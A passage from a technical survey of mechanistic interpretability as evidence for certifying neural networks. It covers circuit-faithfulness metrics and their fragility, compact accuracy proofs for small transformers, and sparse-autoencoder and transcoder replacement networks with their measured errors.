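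A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that seven classes of heads carry out this procedure. A head "attends to" a token when it takes information from that token.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
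| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | 4 | Use that copied information to send a similar position signal |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
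| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers stop working |

### Finding the heads by patching

In activation patching, researchers run the model on two inputs and copy one component's activity from one run into the other. Here the second input was the same sentence with three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. If copying a head's activity from that run made the logit difference fall sharply, the head had been carrying information needed for the task.

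The inserted activity also changes what later heads do, so a fall in the score does not show whether a head acts directly or through others. Wang and colleagues therefore developed path patching, which lets the inserted activity reach only a chosen target while every other head keeps its original values. They began at the output and found the name movers, then looked for heads that influence them, and continued back towards the input.

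Further experiments tested the role of each class. For instance, when a name mover attends fully to a name, that name is among its five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads turned out to send two signals, one for the position of the first "John" and one for the name itself. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one or both signals were wrong. The results of six such experiments roughly fit the formula

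logit difference ≈ 2.31P + 0.99T

where P is 1 for the right position and −1 for the wrong one, and T is 1 for the right name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the wrong one. With both signals wrong, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model now answered "John". This is good evidence about causes, because a specific change inside the model altered the answer in the direction the account predicts.

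In another experiment, removing all three name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. An engineer who relied on ablation alone could have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

### Three criteria for a circuit

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it by replacing the head's activity with its average over sentences that used the same template and three unrelated names. The average no longer identifies a particular name but preserves whatever is constant across those sentences, such as the fact that a name should come next. The circuit therefore explains why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John", but not why it predicts a name at all. Wang and colleagues also left the blocks of neurons between the attention layers in place, although the model cannot do the task when all of these blocks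 after the first layer are ablated.

Write F(C) for the average logit difference with only circuit C intact, F(M) for that of the whole model, and C∖K for the circuit after removing a set of components K. The criteria are:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of C.
- **Minimality:** for every component v in C, there is a set K of other components in C for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

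Testing for completeness can reveal a backup route that a circuit leaves out. Suppose a model has two identical routes to the answer, either of which is enough, and a researcher includes only one in the circuit. The circuit is faithful, since it gives the same answers as the model. But if the researcher removes that route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit stops working while the model still works through the other route.

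The circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference, leaving a faithfulness gap of 0.46. Every head also passed the minimality test, though some had an effect of only about 1% of the original score.

Completeness was harder to establish. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues had to choose which ones to try. The gaps were small when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. But when they used a search program to pick heads one at a time and make the gap as large as possible, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. The sets found this way mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret most of these sets.

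*Interpretability in the Wild* also tested a simpler circuit that leaves out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but even random removals were enough to show that it was less complete. Someone choosing between the two by faithfulness alone would therefore pick the circuit that explains less.

### Why a faithful circuit may not name the cause

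"Faithfulness" in these formulas compares the model's average logit difference over a task distribution with the circuit's. This is a looser test than fidelity, the input-by-input agreement used for extracted rules. Suppose the model's logit difference is 6 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 1 on the first and 6 on the second. Both average 3.5, so the circuit gets a perfect score even though it matches the model on neither sentence. An assessor needs faithfulness in a different sense, that the circuit identifies the internal causes of the output, and the evidence for that comes more from the patching experiments than from the 87% score.

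The causal account helped to predict a weakness. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the part about the gift, so that both names occurred twice. The model rated "John" as more likely than "Mary" in 23% of cases, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

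A developer could use an explanation in this way to look for counter-evidence. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. They also do not fully understand what happens inside the model when it processes these examples, because the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" too, a pattern not seen with the original sentences, so the circuit does not completely explain the failure.

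### How the score changes with the test

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the faithfulness test with small changes. None of these changes was unusual, since the seven earlier studies they compared had each used a different ablation method.

| Change to the original test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole heads | Much higher |
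| Insert activity from one other sentence instead of an average | Lower, clearly so only when ablating whole heads |
| Ablate at every token position, not just those outside the circuit | Lower |
| Compute the average activity from more sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences that begin "John and Mary", with the giver first | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence before averaging | Higher |

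The last change, computing a percentage for each sentence before averaging, can change the score substantially. Suppose the logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5 for the model, and 3 and 1 for the circuit. Averaging the differences first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 2 out of 2.25, or 89%. Computing the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

Ablating connections at the token positions that the circuit specifies gave a median score well over 100%, so the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Miller and colleagues find this particularly concerning because this version of the test best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed. Scores also varied widely between sentences, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, and a safety claim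 usually has to cover individual cases.

These results do not make circuits arbitrary. Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers compiled from known instructions, so they knew the right circuit in advance. In one of these models, one connection carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every input, so replacing the connection's activity with activity from another input changes nothing, but setting it to zero breaks the model. The connection belongs in the circuit only if working out positions is part of the task. Three automated search methods had seemed to miss parts of the right circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once the reference circuit was defined using the same kind of ablation as the search. A developer who submits a circuit should therefore state the ablation as exactly as the declared inputs.

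### Statistical tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used statistical tests instead of judging whether a gap is "small". A circuit passes their equivalence test if it and the model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random example. It passes the independence test if the performance of the model without the circuit is unrelated to the performance of the whole model. It passes the minimality test if removing any of its connections has a larger effect than removing a connection from a random path added to the circuit.

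| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in Python documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The indirect-object circuit failed every test, and Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its connections with little effect. Its failure on minimality is compatible with Wang and colleagues' earlier result because the two tests differed. Wang and colleagues could remove other heads before checking whether a given head mattered, while Shi and colleagues removed connections from the intact circuit. A backup head would look useless in Shi and colleagues' test because its main role begins only after the name movers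 are removed.

Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones and found that the indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The circuit therefore clearly includes something important. That is enough for a research finding, but an assessor needs to know what the parts of the model outside the circuit can do.

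A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the test detects no problem, which is more likely with less data. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests would miss a real difference. For certification, the developer should have to show that any difference is below a stated limit.

### Different circuits that pass the same tests

Even perfect scores would not show that a circuit is the only one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates this with a toy network that has two yes-or-no inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. Component v₁ copies x₂, while v₂ and v₃ copy x₁. Components v₄ and v₅ switch on when the inputs differ, and v₆ is always off. The output is 1 when an odd number of components is on, so it always equals x₂.

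| x₁ | x₂ | Whole network | v₁ alone | v₂ and v₄ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two circuits share no components. One reads x₂ directly, and the other computes it from x₁ and whether the inputs differ. If ablation means switching a component off, both satisfy all three of Wang and colleagues' criteria exactly. Each circuit matches the network on every input, still matches it after any of the circuit's components are removed from both the circuit and the network, and contains no unnecessary components.

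Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that such cases are common in small networks trained on toy tasks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that the team could list every candidate explanation, and found that several circuits reproduced the same behaviour and that one circuit could have several interpretations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size.

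Later studies looked for the same problem in trained language models. In models from three families, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of the neuron groups that a researcher would report. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, changing the inputs while keeping the task the same led to circuits with different parts but interchangeable functions. If that holds generally, an assessor could still accept a claim about what the circuit computes, but not a claim that these particular parts are the only ones responsible. Uniqueness matters less if the explanation only has to predict behaviour than if the developer plans to remove a hazard by disabling the circuit, because another circuit may produce the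 same behaviour.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, disputes the reassuring interpretation for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Mahale ran automated circuit discovery with different combinations of published settings, such as the type of ablation and the measure of success, and 7,561 combinations produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers. A company might file this kind of statement under the European Union's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems.

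Two randomly chosen analyses led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, that the behaviour is in the early layers, came from 41.1% of analyses, and the next most common, that it is in the late layers, came from 28.5%. Mahale proposes that a company should file such a statement only if a large enough share of defensible analyses agree on it. Even the loosest standard the study considered required 80% agreement.

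The 73.2% overstates the problem. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and about 18% of the pairs compared circuits at the two extremes, which could share at most 0.1% of their connections. The smallest circuits also chose the right name only about half the time, so few researchers would put them forward as explanations. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statement, disagreement fell to 27.1%. Random circuits compared in the same way disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the discovered circuits carry some information. But a method that gives two competent analysts different locations for the same behaviour in over a quarter of cases provides weak evidence of where that behaviour is located.

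### The cost of finding the best circuit

Searching harder will not necessarily solve these problems. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) analyses many versions of the search for simple layered networks and proves that many are intractable in the worst case, and that even finding approximate answers can be intractable. GPT-2 small has 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets of heads, or about 2 × 10⁴³. As with rule extraction, particular networks may be easier, but a developer cannot promise to find the smallest circuit for every model.

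Less ambitious searches are feasible. Adolfi and colleagues show that it is easy to find a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which has at least one component whose removal makes it fail the faithfulness test. The method removes components in a fixed order. The whole model passes the test and an empty circuit fails, so at some point removing one more component turns a pass into a failure. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about eight tests for 144 heads. The resulting circuit may still contain many unnecessary components.

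### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad and colleagues found a way to prove that a circuit matches its model on more than a sample. Their input guarantee covers every input z within a distance ε of a chosen example:

|circuit(z) − model(z)| ≤ δ

where δ is the permitted difference between the outputs. To prove it, they join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input, then use a verification program to bound the difference between the two outputs. This is the approach used for the collision-avoidance networks, applied to a network and its explanation together.

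The input guarantee fixes the ablated components at one value, such as zero. A separate patching guarantee addresses the problem that Miller and colleagues identified. It covers every combination of values those components could take on inputs from a declared region, so the result no longer depends on one replacement value. It applies only to the chosen examples, but the verifier can check both guarantees together.

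The experiments used small image networks. Hadad and colleagues compared certified circuits with circuits that had passed an ordinary test on sampled inputs:

| Images | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Certified circuits that held | Average time to find a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 100% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 100% | 10 minutes |
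| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 100% | 17 minutes |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 100% | 3 minutes |

The sampling method took less than a second in each case. Certified circuits were only slightly larger, averaging 6.8 components on the aircraft images compared with 5.8 for sampled circuits, so the guarantee mainly requires more computing time. The low figures for sampled circuits show that agreement on a sample can be weak evidence of agreement on nearby inputs.

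*Certified Circuits* (2026) provides a different guarantee, that the discovery method will return the same circuit after limited changes to the set of examples. That would help with the disagreement between analysts if they used slightly different data, but not if they used different ablations.

A certificate from Hadad and colleagues' method still does not identify the true cause, since both circuits in their toy network match the network exactly. It also does not prove that the model's answers are right, which researchers have proved for some very small transformers. The certified regions contain only slightly altered versions of particular pictures, as in other proofs about image networks. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification programs cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

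Language adds another difficulty, because a sentence can't be altered slightly the way a picture can. Changing one word can reverse the meaning. For the indirect-object task, a developer could instead list every input. The 15 templates, two name orders, 100 first names and 20 places and objects produce at most about 119 million sentences, few enough to run through both GPT-2 small and the circuit. Comparing the outputs would give the circuit's exact fidelity on that list, and such exhaustive testing counts as analysis. The result would not cover text outside the list, such as the passage in which Mary had a good day.

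## Accuracy proofs for small transformers that find a maximum

An engineer could run GPT-2 small on all 119 million template sentences without understanding its circuit. This stops being possible as inputs get longer, because each added word multiplies the number of inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of the mechanism to avoid most of the runs and still prove a result that covers every input. The transformers it studies have the deliberately simple task of returning the largest of K whole numbers.

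A brute-force proof tests the model on every input and gives its exact accuracy. A compact proof takes fewer steps and gives only a lower bound, such as "at least 95%". If the explanation it relies on is poor, the bound may fall to 0%, which researchers call vacuous because it holds for any model.

### How the models find the largest number

In the main experiments, K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Each model has a single attention head and no MLP layers. Gross and colleagues trained 151 models from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of the inputs. The models average 99.92% accuracy over all inputs.

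The researchers worked out the mechanism in one model and then took measurements showing that the others work the same way. The head gives each number in the sequence a score s and converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

weight of number i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + exp(s₄))

Raising a number by one adds about 1.24 to its score, which multiplies the attention it gets relative to the other numbers by about 3.4. In the sequence 7, 40, 38, 12, the 40 gets about 92% of the attention and the 38 gets nearly all the rest.

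The head then copies what it attends to, so attending to a 40 raises the logit for "40" above the others. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of those. The answer hardly depends on the order of the numbers or on the direct path, through which the last number affects the answer without passing through the head.

### A proof from 179,000 checks

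The simplest compact proof is called cubic because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It relies on a theorem about attention, which can be illustrated with the sequence 20, 31, 40, 12 and the wrong answer "31". The wrong answer's lead is its logit minus the logit for the correct answer, "40". Ignoring small effects of position, which the proof handles separately, the lead for this sequence must lie between the leads for 20, 20, 40, 12 and for 31, 31, 40, 12. If both of those are negative, the lead for the original sequence is negative too, so the model cannot output "31".

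It is therefore enough to check "pure" sequences, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The procedure is:

1. Calculate tables of how much attention each number draws and how much it adds to each logit, with separate tables for position and the direct path.
2. Choose a largest number m, a last number q, and a count c of the remaining positions that hold something smaller than m.
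3. For each number t below m, suppose that t fills all c positions. Use the tables to find the greatest lead that any wrong answer could have, assuming the least favourable order and position effects.
4. Put t in a set S if that lead is negative. The theorem then guarantees a correct answer for every mixture of numbers from S in those positions.
5. Count the guaranteed sequences. There are (K−1 choose c) × |S|ᶜ of them, where |S| is the size of S.
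6. Add the counts for all choices of m, q and c, and divide by the number of possible inputs.

Suppose m is 40, q is 12 and c is 2, and the check succeeds for every t from 0 to 37 but fails for 38 and 39. S then has 38 members, so the model is guaranteed to be right on 3 × 38² = 4,332 of the 3 × 40² = 4,800 sequences. The procedure counts the other 468 as errors, although the model may get many of them right. This takes 40 checks instead of 4,800 runs. Covering all the choices of m, q and c takes about 179,000 checks instead of 16.8 million runs, and each check takes little computation because the tables already contain most of the arithmetic.

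### Proof length, tightness and understanding

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of a shorter "sub-cubic" proof. They also trained 604 models on longer sequences or a larger vocabulary. The table gives the average guaranteed accuracy and the approximate number of arithmetic operations when the input numbers range from 0 to 63.

| Proof | Operations, K = 4 | Guarantee, K = 4 | Operations, K = 20 | Guarantee, K = 20 |
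|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% | 2¹⁴⁸ | Not feasible |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% | 2²⁹ | 88.4% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2²⁴ | 56.1% |
| Sub-cubic, with cheaper estimates of attention and the direct path | 2²¹ | 28.3% | 2²⁴ | 32.1% |

For K = 20, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, while the cubic proof takes under two minutes.

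A sub-cubic proof cannot check every combination of m, q and t, so it relies on the head giving very little attention to numbers well below the largest. A number four below the largest gets about 1/140 as much attention, so its exact effect on the logits hardly matters. The proof sets a minimum gap, treats all numbers beyond it as a group, and assumes the worst effect that any member could have. It counts sequences with a number inside the gap as errors. These made up about 6.9% of sequences for the model the researchers examined most closely.

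The guarantee also weakens when parts of the model are estimated separately. Suppose one quantity rises from 0 to 10 while another falls from 0 to −10, so their sum is always 0. Adding their separate minimums gives −10 instead. The range calculation for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) lost information in the same way. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average trend from one quantity to the other before taking minimums. Without this step, the sub-cubic guarantee for K = 4 drops from 70.2% to 34.9%.

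Gross and colleagues measure understanding by counting the values that a proof must still calculate because the explanation does not supply them. Brute force leaves about a billion such values, one for each possible answer to each input. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000, and the sub-cubic proofs leave between 4,000 and 8,000. Shorter proofs thus use more understanding, but their guarantees are weaker. Gross and colleagues attribute the weaker guarantees to compression, since a short description of a model leaves out detail unless the model really is that simple.

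Among proofs of the same type, a better explanation gives a better guarantee. The researchers measured how completely one pattern, more attention to larger numbers, dominated each model's attention scores. For one type of proof, this measure accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee between models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly presents compact proofs as a way to grade any causal explanation for accuracy and simplicity. Comparing two explanations fairly requires proofs of roughly the same length.

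Compact proofs also avoid a problem with circuit scores. Miller and colleagues found that these scores depend on what researchers substitute for the ablated activity. A proof must hold even for the most harmful possible replacement for whatever the explanation omits, so researchers cannot choose a favourable one.

### Errors without structure

Assuming the worst greatly weakens a proof when the unexplained part of a model looks like random noise. Attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, which are grids of numbers. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix and found no structure in what was left. In the model they examined most closely, these leftovers change the difference between two scores by at most 1.85. Increasing an input number by one adds about 7 on the same scale, so the noise is harmless. The earlier figure of 1.24 is this same increase after the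 model divides the scores by √32.

Finding the 1.85 requires multiplying all the leftovers together, and a shorter proof has to avoid that work. The cheaper methods give much larger estimates:

| How the noise is bounded | Largest possible change in score difference | Equivalent change in the input number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Compare entries within rows, without multiplying all four | 7.9 | 1.1 |
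| Bound the largest stretching effect of each matrix | 43 | 6 |
| Compare entries within rows, one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Bound the overall size of each matrix | 2,732 | 390 |

The numbers only go up to 63, so the last estimate cannot even rule out that the head prefers a 0 to a 63.

The estimates grow because they cover the worst case, in which all the errors point the same way, while random errors mostly cancel. Each multiplication in these models adds up 32 products. If each product is randomly 1 or −1, the total is typically around 6, but it could be 32. A worst-case estimate is then nearly six times too large after one multiplication and about 180 times too large after three. The actual matrices behave similarly. Multiplying their overall sizes gives 1,932, whereas the overall size of their product is about 12.

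Large models have many more layers in which noise can build up. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why it doesn't. In *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross calls unstructured noise the remaining bottleneck.

One response is to stop assuming the worst. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the approach of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on finding the maximum. ARC also wants to use an understanding of a network to verify that it will not behave dangerously in unforeseen situations, but with mathematical explanations that need not be proofs. In one of ARC's examples, the task is to estimate the sum of twenty terms when only two of them, 5 and 4, are known. Assuming that the other eighteen average 4.5 gives an estimate of 90. Estimates like this do not grow out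 of control, but they can be wrong even when every step follows the rules. An assessor would need some other reason to believe that the unexamined terms were similar to the known ones.

### Networks that combine permutations

Later studies applied the method to networks with hidden neurons. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) covers networks that add numbers as on a clock face, using neurons that approximate an integral. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used compact proofs to settle a disagreement between two published explanations.

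Wu and colleagues studied networks that take two rearrangements of five objects and return the result of performing one after the other. Five objects have 120 arrangements, so there are 14,400 possible pairs. One earlier team had explained such networks through matrices that represent the rearrangements, and another through subsets of rearrangements that a neuron treats alike. Wu and colleagues found a more detailed structure that accounts for both observations.

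Their verifier, a program that calculates a guaranteed accuracy, builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It finds the margin by which the right answer's logit exceeds the next highest in the idealised network, then bounds how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones. If the margin is 10 and the difference cannot reduce it by more than 4, the real network must also be right. The idealised network is so symmetrical that one run gives the margin for every input. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes proofs similarly split into a part about a simplified network and a part connecting it to the original, but without a human explanation of the mechanism.

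Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, and the verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. For about half the networks, the guarantee was 0%. When the researchers inspected these networks, they found that many did not follow the explanation. They did not know their understanding was incomplete until the proofs failed.

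The explanation based on subsets guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network, even though it correctly described the individual neurons in all the networks. It did not specify how the neurons combine to produce the answer. Ablation-style experiments had not revealed this gap. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which the explanation could not be right, the results still supported it. However, a failed proof is weaker evidence, because the person who turned the explanation into a calculation may have been too pessimistic.

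### An attempt at larger models

People had to design each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to construct one automatically from a crosscoder, a network trained to describe the activity in several layers of a model with a single set of features. The proof moves through the model one layer at a time:

error after the layer ≤ L × error before the layer + new error in the layer

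L is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If L is 3 for each of six layers and none of them adds new error, an initial error of 0.01 could still grow to about 7.3.

Some of the new error comes from treating each neuron as if it responded only to its strongest feature. In ordinary crosscoders, that feature supplies on average about 30% of a neuron's total feature input. A training penalty raised the share to 80% and increased the crosscoder's reconstruction error by about 20%. The main experiments used a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The resulting bounds are useful for a single block of neurons but vacuous for the whole model. The training penalty had similar effects on models of very different sizes, so the unsolved problem is how to extend a guarantee through all the layers.

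### What the assessor has to trust

A valid compact proof changes what the assessor has to examine. Wu and colleagues require their verifier to return a true lower bound whatever explanation it receives, so a mistaken or dishonest explanation can weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false. Similarly, bad gaps in the sub-cubic proof only reduce the number of guaranteed sequences. Searching for good gaps can take longer than brute force, but the proof only has to check the ones it is given.

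The explanation could therefore come from a developer who badly wants approval, or from an AI system that nobody trusts. Gross had this use in mind, and asked what people would need to trust a system that finds explanations automatically. The idea is familiar in software verification, and Filan (2025) mentions in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* that Gross had helped verify encryption code used for secure websites.

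To accept the proved claim, the assessor does not need separate measurements of the explanation's fidelity, faithfulness or completeness. It also does not matter whether another circuit could explain the same behaviour, unless the developer plans to disable the circuit the explanation identifies.

The assessor still has to rely on the general argument that the calculation always gives a valid lower bound, and on the program that performs it. Gross and colleagues prove the cubic argument in detail but only sketch parts of the sub-cubic one. They also leave rounding error for later work, though they expect existing methods can bound it. A certification project would need to complete the sub-cubic argument and bound the rounding error.

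Mitsch argues in *Formal Artifacts as Explanations for System Correctness in Cyber-Physical Systems* that formal methods can also help explain the evidence to the people certifying a system. The cubic proof could do this by listing the combinations of numbers for which it failed to guarantee a correct answer. An assessor could then ask for tests of those cases.

### Tasks without a specification

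The theorems that Gross and colleagues prove have the form

average of f(right answer, model's answer) ≥ b

where f is a scoring rule, b is the guaranteed score, and the average covers a stated distribution of inputs. The distribution matters because the 95.3% guarantee gives every sequence equal weight. It leaves about 790,000 sequences unproved, although the average model gets only about 13,000 wrong. If the sequences in service mostly contained two large numbers close together, the proof might guarantee much less. Gross and colleagues can recalculate the bound for another distribution, since they prove each group of inputs separately, but they warn that it may then be poor.

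A greater difficulty is that an accuracy proof needs a scoring rule that someone can write down, and most tasks that need a network, such as recognising a pedestrian, have no such rule. For finding a maximum, the rule gives 1 if the answer is the largest number and 0 otherwise. Anyone who can write that rule can also write a short program that returns the largest number, so the task doesn't need a network. The same is true of combining rearrangements.

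A partial specification is sometimes possible, as it was for the collision-avoidance networks. A developer could specify, for example, that a language model should choose "Mary" in the indirect-object sentences. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as one method among several but objects that many papers substantially over-claim. That criticism applies to the claim that a proof would make a language model safe, unless someone has defined "safe" for every input the proof covers. No formula defines whether an answer would help someone plan an attack. A developer could use a second model to score the answers, but the theorem would then be about that model's scores, including the wrong ones.

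## Replacement networks for language models and their certified error

Even when nobody can write a rule that defines a dangerous answer, a developer can look inside the model for signs that it is dealing with a dangerous subject. In large language models, researchers usually look for those signs in a replacement network, a sparse, readable network that they train to imitate part of the model. Like extracted rules, this network is a surrogate, so an assessor needs to know how much it can differ from the model. Barez and colleagues list this "proxy fidelity problem" among the open problems of mechanistic interpretability. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved limits on this difference for several language models.

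### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Many neurons in a language model fire on several unrelated kinds of input. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents each concept as a direction in its activation space and represents more concepts than it has neurons. This is possible because a space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, and concepts represented by such directions hardly interfere with each other.

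Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to recover those directions. It takes the list of numbers x that the model keeps for a token, calculates the activity of a large set of units called features, and rebuilds the list from them:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

rebuilt x = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here wᵢ and bᵢ determine when feature i is active, dᵢ is its direction, and c is a constant list. Training minimises the squared difference between x and the rebuilt x, plus a penalty of λ times the sum of fᵢ|dᵢ|. The penalty keeps most features at zero.

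Suppose x is (3, 4) and the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Activities of 3 and 4 on the first two directions rebuild x exactly, and so does an activity of 5 on the third direction alone. The penalty is 7λ for the first description and 5λ for the second, so training pushes the autoencoder towards the second. The calculation does not depend on which description matches what the model's later layers do with x.

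A transcoder uses the same formulas as a sparse autoencoder, which is trained to reproduce the list of numbers it receives. The transcoder instead receives the input to one of the model's blocks of neurons and is trained to reproduce the block's output, so it imitates the block's computation.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. The largest had 34 million features, but 65% of them were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the autoencoders' reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. One feature was active on both mentions and photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge. Others concerned deception and dangerous content. The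 researchers caution that a feature for lying is not evidence that the model lies, because even a model that never lies needs to represent the concept. They also acknowledge that their set of features is incomplete and that they lack a rigorous way to check whether it captures the model's computations.

Each feature also needs a label. Usually a language model writes one after reading the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and the label can be plausible but wrong. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) checked their labels for addition features by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and found numerous mistakes. For instance, they had thought one feature responded to every sum ending in 5, when it responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. But nobody can run every input that might activate a feature labelled "harmful request".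 Automatic label scores are not a reliable check either, since Ladner and Althoff cite a finding that the scores are similar for trained models and for models with random weights.

### Attribution graphs and their errors

Ameisen and colleagues used transcoders to trace how a model produces a particular answer. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the output of the neuron blocks in that layer and every later layer, which shortens the chains of features a reader has to follow. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on an 18-layer research model, then substituted it for all the model's neuron blocks. The resulting network predicted the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts.

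In the terms used for extracted rules, that is a fidelity of 50%, well below that of any of TREPAN's decision trees. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a language model chooses among thousands of tokens and the test left out prompts on which the model was more than 80% confident.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add a correction at each layer equal to the transcoder's error there. They also hold fixed the attention weights between tokens. The corrected network matches the model exactly on that prompt, but the corrections guarantee this, so the match is no evidence that the network and the model work the same way.

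An attribution graph is a diagram of this corrected network. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and the corrections, which appear as error nodes. The link from feature s to feature t has the strength

activity of s × weight from s to t

and the links into a feature add up to its total input. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the main paths start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". They run through features for writing each word's first letter to a feature for writing "DAG".

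Error nodes have no inputs, so a reader cannot trace the computation back past one. Two scores measure how much they limit the explanation. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from tokens and features rather than error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that a reader can trace back to the prompt without reaching an error node.

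Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from a feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 80% of its input from a token and 20% from another error node. The completeness score is 80%, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. One of the published graphs has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph for the same prompt scores 0.78 and 0.37, presumably because its chains are longer and pass through more error nodes.

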